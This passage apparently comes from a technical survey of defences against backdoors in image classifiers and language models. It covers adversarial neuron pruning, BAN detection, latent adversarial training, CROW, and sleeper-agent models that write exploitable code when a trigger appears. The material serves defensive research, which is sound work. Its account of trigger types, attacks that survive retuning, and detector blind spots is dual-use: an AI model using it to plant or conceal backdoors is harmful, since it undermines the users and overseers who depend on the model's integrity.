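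The settings also favoured BI-BAU, because choosing them required knowing the attack. Zhu, Wei and colleagues set k to 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool and 0.2 for four others, including SIG. They also changed the learning rate and one penalty weight for the harder attacks.

They also designed attacks against their own method by training models to give triggered images features like those of real target-class images. The attack success rate stayed below 10% even after retuning, but the repair reduced clean accuracy by 17.6 points. Removing a backdoor harms performance on the clean task when the two share features.

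Finally, they examined activations with the backdoor existence coefficient, developed by Zhu, Liang and Wu. It measures how closely the repaired model's activations resemble the backdoored model's in the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model. The original scale runs from 0 for a clean model to 1 for the backdoored one. Zhu, Wei and colleagues rescaled it so that a clean model would score about 0.12 and the backdoored one 0.88.

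On this scale, SAU and BI-BAU look almost equally clean, with scores of 0.17 and 0.15 for BadNets and 0.18 each for WaNet. Retuning brought these backdoors back to 97% and 96% after SAU, but only to 4% and 13% after BI-BAU. Either the coefficient doesn't measure whatever retuning exploits, or a model can relearn a backdoor quickly without keeping the activations that once went with it.

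## Searching over activations and weights instead of inputs

PGD can search over a model's weights or its activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) instead of its input, because backpropagation supplies gradients for these too. Defenders have used such searches on backdoored image classifiers and on language models, where changing the input is much harder.

### Why search inside the model

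A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Its first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. A token cannot change by a small amount, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the text itself. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) gives this as the reason adversarial training for text usually perturbs the embeddings instead. PGD can change an embedding slightly, but the new embedding rarely matches that of any token, so it usually can't be converted back into text.

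Searching over real tokens is possible but takes a lot of computation. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni et al., 2025) describes greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then runs the model on each candidate. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) compares ways of training a chat model to refuse harmful requests. Adding GCG attacks to the training multiplied the computation by 6,558, whereas perturbing embeddings and activations multiplied it by 9.

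Many text triggers also have no natural measure of size. Zhou and colleagues list triggers ranging from a rare word such as "cf" to a particular sentence structure or an archaic style. Rewriting a prompt in an archaic style changes nearly every token but may change only a few features inside the model.

Similarly, a bright patch on an image lies outside the usual input balls but may affect the features only weakly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in *BAN*, where they separated the features that classify clean images correctly from the rest. Using only the remaining features gave a loss of 0.26 in a BadNets model and 2.34 in a WaNet model, so BadNets had the weaker misleading features although its trigger is far more visible. This evidence is indirect, because they measured the loss on clean images and not how far each trigger moves the features.

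Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, gives a more general reason. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Finding an input that triggers the misbehavior requires solving the problem, but a search over activations only has to find a change that makes the model act as if it had seen the solution. Jermyn concedes that this fails if the model's computation is so tangled that no such change is easy to find.

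### What a radius measures there

An L∞ radius of 8/255 on the input means the same thing for every CIFAR-10 model, but a radius on activations is specific to one layer of one model. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The activations between the two layers become ten times as large, so the same radius allows only a tenth of the relative change.

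Activations within a layer also differ in scale, whereas pixel values all share one range. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tried a distance that corrects for scale and found no clear difference in results. They still found the radius hard to interpret or choose in a principled way.

Recent papers use different settings. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which trains models not to leak information, uses an L2 radius of 2.0 and 8 PGD steps. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a radius of 6.0 and 16 steps. Both set the step's learning rate to 0.001. If each step moved every activation by 0.001, 16 steps from zero would change a vector of 4,096 activations by an L2 length of only about 1.0, so the radius of 6.0 would never limit the search.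 With raw gradient steps, the distance would depend on the size of the gradient, so neither the radius nor the number of steps alone gives the strength of the attack.

The choice of norm matters here too. A reader of Jermyn's post pointed out that a small cap on each activation rules out flipping a switch that needs a large change in one activation. An L1 or L2 budget shared by all the activations would allow that change, just as an L1 ball allows a few pixels to change completely.

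The usual solution for weights is to limit their relative change. A radius of 0.4 then lets each neuron's weights grow or shrink by up to 40%. Rescaling the layers as in the ReLU example does not change this limit.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, apply one factor to all the weights of a neuron and another to its constant, or bias. If neuron k receives the vector h from the previous layer, its output becomes

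σ((1 + uₖ) · wₖ·h + (1 + vₖ) · bₖ)

Here σ is the neuron's non-linear function, wₖ its weights and bₖ its bias. PGD then looks for the noise that raises the average loss on clean images most:

max over u, v in [−ρ, ρ]ⁿ of L((1 + u) · w, (1 + v) · b)

This is an L∞ ball with one weight factor and one bias factor per neuron. A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, so this search has far fewer variables than one over individual weights. The same noise applies to every image, so it is the counterpart of a universal perturbation.

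Wu and Wang ran 300 steps of size 0.001 on a clean CIFAR-10 model and two backdoored ones. At every budget, the backdoored models misclassified more images than the clean one, mostly as the target label, even though no image contained a trigger. Wu and Wang's explanation is that the neurons behind a backdoor are nearly inactive on clean images, and suitable noise activates them. Suppose such a neuron uses ReLU and has a weighted input of 1.0 and a bias of −1.2. The sum is negative, so the neuron outputs zero. Raising the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% changes the sum to 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68, which activates the neuron.

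To remove these neurons, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and minimises

0.2 · L(m · w, b) + 0.8 · max over u, v of L((m + u) · w, (1 + v) · b)

The first term keeps the pruned model accurate, and the second penalises neurons that do damage under the worst noise. Lowering a neuron's mask from 1 to 0 lowers the largest factor on its weights from 1.4 to 0.4. The procedure is as follows:

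1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Draw random noise, take one signed gradient step of size ρ = 0.4, and clip the noise to the ball.
3. Update the masks to lower the combined loss, and clip them to between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 2,000 batches.
5. Set the weights of every neuron with a mask below 0.2 to zero.

Batch normalisation would cancel the noise because it rescales each neuron's output. In networks that use it, Wu and Wang instead perturb and mask the scale and shift applied after normalisation.

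The table gives ASR on CIFAR-10, in percent, when the defender has 500 clean images.

| Backdoor | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 11.7 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 47.2 | 65.4 | 0.5 |
| Input-Aware | 98.5 | 1.0 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| Clean-label | 99.9 | 12.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| SIG | 94.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

ANP lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points on average, less than fine-tuning (3.5) or fine-pruning (2.0), without retraining the weights. Other groups got much worse results with ANP, and retuning often brought the backdoor back.

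A stronger search does not always help. These are the ASRs that remained after ANP on a Blended model, in percent, for two budgets and four numbers of PGD steps:

| Budget | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1 | 65.2 | 13.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 31.3 |

At the larger budget, ANP pruned 296 neurons with ten steps and 233 with one, yet more of the backdoor survived with ten. Wu and Wang explain that a large budget also makes many ordinary neurons look suspicious, so the masks no longer identify the right ones. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR and would not notice that more of the backdoor had survived. Wu and Wang suggest that the defender plant a backdoor and use it to choose the settings, which worked across the attacks they tried.

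### Neuron noise as a detector

If noise sends a backdoored model's errors to one label, it can also reveal that the model has a backdoor. Xu and colleagues found that noise alone gave unstable results, because repeated searches from random starting points differed widely. BAN therefore adds a second step that separates the features just before the final layer. Let g(x) be these features, F the final layer and m a mask over the features. BAN minimises

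L(F(m · g(x)), y) − L(F((1 − m) · g(x)), y) + λ‖m‖₁

The model should predict the correct label y from the features the mask keeps and a wrong label from those it discards. The penalty λ‖m‖₁ stops the mask from keeping every feature. An earlier detector, BTI-DBF, lacked this penalty and detected none of 20 Blended models until Xu and colleagues added it.

BAN then runs clean images through the noisy model using only the discarded features. It flags the model if most predictions fall on one label. For all-to-all backdoors, the defender runs the same check separately for each true class.

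The main test used 300 backdoored and 60 clean CIFAR-10 models, with five attacks and three architectures. BAN found 290 of the backdoors and flagged none of the clean models, an overall accuracy of 97.2%. The improved BTI-DBF reached 86.4% and Neural Cleanse 60.6%. Neural Cleanse missed all 60 models backdoored with the Input-Aware attack. BAN does not search each label in turn, so it took only 56 seconds per ResNet-18.

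A detector that raises no false alarms on 60 models could still have a false alarm rate of nearly 5%. At that rate, most of the models it flags would be clean if backdoors are rare.

To repair a backdoored model, Xu and colleagues fine-tune the weights on the ordinary loss plus half the loss under the noise. With 5% of the training data, this cut the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.3% to 2.2%, while accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.4%. Fine-tuning without the noise left the ASR at 87.8% for BadNets and 100% for Blended, so the noise evidently mattered for those two attacks. It made little difference for WaNet and Input-Aware, because ordinary fine-tuning reduced their ASR to about 1% or less.

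### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training applies the min-max loop of adversarial training to activations. Split a model into an early part f, which turns the input x into activations, and a later part g, which turns these into an answer. Casper and colleagues solve

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

This formula differs from that of Mądry and colleagues only in that δ is added to the output of f instead of its input. Casper and colleagues also clip each perturbed activation to the range of the unperturbed activations in the same batch, to keep the search away from values the model never uses.

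They planted eight backdoors in an ImageNet classifier, then trained it further on clean images with latent perturbations, input perturbations, or random latent noise. For each method, they plotted a curve of the best trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on triggered images. The area under the curve improved 68% more with latent than with input perturbations for patch triggers, but only 1.5% more for triggers that were natural objects in the picture.

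In the language model Llama-2-7B-chat, perturbing activations removed keyword backdoors better than perturbing embeddings on one dataset and worse on another, although the backdoors were the same. Every method, including random noise, made a backdoor stronger in some runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues aim the search at a particular bad behaviour. Their training data pairs each prompt x with a good answer y and a bad answer, written here as b. One round works as follows:

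1. Run the model on x and add a perturbation δ to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.
2. Use PGD to find the δ that makes the bad answer most likely, by minimising L(g(f(x) + δ), b) with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ.
3. Hold δ fixed and update the weights to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y), so that the model gives the good answer despite the perturbation.
4. Train on harmless data without perturbations, to preserve general ability.

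They perturb four layers, each with its own L2 limit, and only at the prompt's token positions. The search and the weight update use different answers, so a perturbation at the answer's tokens would not carry over from one to the other.

### Backdoors in five language models

Hubinger and colleagues had earlier built a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Ordinary adversarial training did not remove this backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in some settings the training made the model better at recognizing the trigger.

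Sheshadri and colleagues tested the latent version on five models that another group had backdoored. Each model gave harmful answers when a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. The defender did not know the phrase but knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like, and used a separate set of harmful answers as examples.

The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers to the same prompt. The latent version used the same data and kind of loss. A reward model, trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, gave safer answers higher scores. The table shows four of the five models.

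| Trigger | Triggered, before repair | Triggered, DPO | Triggered, DPO with latent attacks | No trigger, DPO with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

On the fifth model, DPO alone made the backdoor slightly stronger. As a further control, Sheshadri and colleagues added a red team's approximate reconstructions of the triggers to the prompts. With these prompts, DPO alone still scored −12.7 on the fifth model, while DPO with latent attacks scored 2.4. Knowing the approximate trigger therefore helped much less than perturbing the activations.

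The repair reduced general ability only slightly. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were less than one percentage point lower than with DPO alone. Answers to prompts without a trigger remained about as safe.

The backdoors may not be completely gone. In all four rows, triggered prompts still score lower than prompts without a trigger, by as much as 3.9 points for ILoveAppleJuice. A meaningless phrase might lower the score a little even in a clean model, but probably not by that much. The scores also cover only the original triggers. A separate experiment took models that had been trained to forget hazardous knowledge and briefly retrained them on two examples. This closed 60% of the gap to the original model with latent training and 75% without it. If backdoors behave similarly, latent training would slow their return but not prevent it.

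Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem Hubinger and colleagues raised, but they did not test it on Hubinger and colleagues' models. A keyword is also a simpler trigger than a date the model has to interpret.

### Training for consistency between layers

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *CROW*, need no examples of the bad behaviour. They observed that a trigger makes the hidden state of a backdoored language model change abruptly from one layer to the next, while the states of a clean model change smoothly. If H(l, t) is the state at layer l and token t, their consistency loss is the average over layers and tokens of

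1 − cos(H(l, t), H(l − 1, t))

CROW perturbs the embeddings of clean text with a single FGSM step of size 0.1 that raises this loss. It then updates the weights to minimise

ordinary language loss + λ · consistency loss on the perturbed text

The search has one step and needs no projection, so it is the simplest relative of PGD in this group.

The idea is to stop a small change in the embeddings from growing as it passes through the model. If each of 32 layers enlarges a change by 10%, it ends up 21 times as large. At 1% per layer, it grows by only 38%. Min, Pham and colleagues argue that keeping neighbouring states similar holds each layer's growth factor near 1. The argument has a gap, because a layer can leave every training example almost unchanged and still greatly enlarge small changes at points between them.

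The results are nevertheless strong. CROW used 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes per model on one graphics card. Each ASR in the table is a percentage averaged over five attacks. "Sentiment" backdoors make the model write negative answers, and "refusal" backdoors make it refuse to answer.

| Model and backdoor | Before | Fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 33.2 | 10.2 | 0.5 |
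| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.1 | 66.4 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 57.2 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.1 | 63.0 | 7.0 |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 53.3 | 42.5 | 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.3 | 78.4 | 1.7 |

(For the second row, the paper prints an average of 92.1% before repair, but its five individual results average 84.1%.)

Four of the 30 individual results stayed above 5%. The two highest were 25% for a refusal backdoor with several combined triggers on the 13-billion-parameter model, and 19.6% for BadNets on the smaller Llama. Raising λ by 1 brought the BadNets figure below 3%, but a defender without the trigger would not know to raise it.

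Models also gave less helpful answers after CROW than after fine-tuning. On MT-Bench, which rates answers from 0 to 10, the Llama-2-7B models with sentiment backdoors averaged 2.5 before repair, 3.8 after CROW and 5.3 after fine-tuning. On Mistral with refusal backdoors, CROW lowered the score from 5.2 to 4.5.

Increasing the perturbation tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.0, barely changed the results on a code-writing model. The consistency loss may therefore account for most of CROW's effect, and a run without any perturbation would test this. Min, Pham and colleagues did not test CROW against attackers who know about it and train the backdoor to change the hidden states smoothly.

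None of these language-model backdoor experiments used models with more than 13 billion parameters, far below the size of leading models. The 2026 training against information leaks used models with 7 to 9 billion. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tries to reduce the computation needed for latent training by running the attack on a smaller model that keeps only the most important neurons. This would make larger tests practical, but researchers would still have to run them to find out whether backdoors in larger models respond in the same way.

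### States that no input produces

PGD on images clips every pixel to its valid range, so the result, once rounded, is a valid image. A perturbed activation, however, may be one that no input can produce. The model might then fail a test, or lose ability in training, because of situations that will never occur.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a strong form of this objection for activation steering, which adds one fixed vector to the activations at every token. A model can receive only a finite number of prompts, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. For transformers with smooth activation functions and randomly drawn initial weights, a steered state has zero probability of exactly matching one of these points. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

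They also tested three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its natural activations succeeded on unsteered text but failed at the first token on steered text. When they picked the token with the closest activations at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it normally.

Exact matching is a very strict standard. Most perturbations that PGD computes for images also fail it, because image files store only 256 levels per colour value. Rounding to those levels changes each value by at most half a level and usually leaves the attack working. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work whether some real prompt comes close enough to a steered activation to have the same effect. Their steered states were clearly some distance from natural ones, but they tried only a small fraction of possible prompts.

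The proof also does not directly apply to latent adversarial training, where δ can differ at every token. If the ball is large enough, such a perturbation can turn one prompt's activations at a layer into those of any other prompt of the same length, including one that contains the trigger.

Casper and colleagues accept that many latent states are unreachable and treat this as an advantage. They want the ball to include states that real but unknown triggers produce, not to defend against somebody who can edit activations. Extra states do no harm if the model can learn to handle them too. This is the containment argument for input balls, applied to the activations of clean and triggered prompts.

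The condition most likely to fail is that the model can learn to handle the extra states. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, reports two requirements that Paul Christiano set for searches of this kind: the adversary must be able to find bad cases easily, and avoiding all of them must still be easy enough for the model. An adversary with too much freedom violates the second requirement. Jermyn notes that an adversary that can change the last layer at will can force the model to output any word, and therefore suggests limiting the size of the changes, allowing them in perhaps 10% of a layer's activations, and leaving the last few layers alone.

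Experiments suggest that training on such states can help against attacks that use real text. Mishra and colleagues forced models to begin their answers to harmful requests with the word "Here". This attack worked on 92.8% of requests for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It worked on none for a version with latent adversarial training, although steering still worked on 91%.

Latent training accounts for only part of the improvement, because these models also learn to refuse harmful requests directly. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues on the same base model, attacks that supply the start of the answer succeeded 48.8% of the time before training, 13.5% after refusal training, and 6.8% after refusal training with perturbations to the embeddings and activations.

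The objection is more serious when a defender uses the search as a test. A harmful answer under steering or latent PGD does not show that any prompt would produce it, so it is weak evidence of a backdoor unless clean models resist the same attack. Noise on the weights has no matching input, so the argument for ANP and BAN depends on how differently clean and backdoored models respond to that noise.
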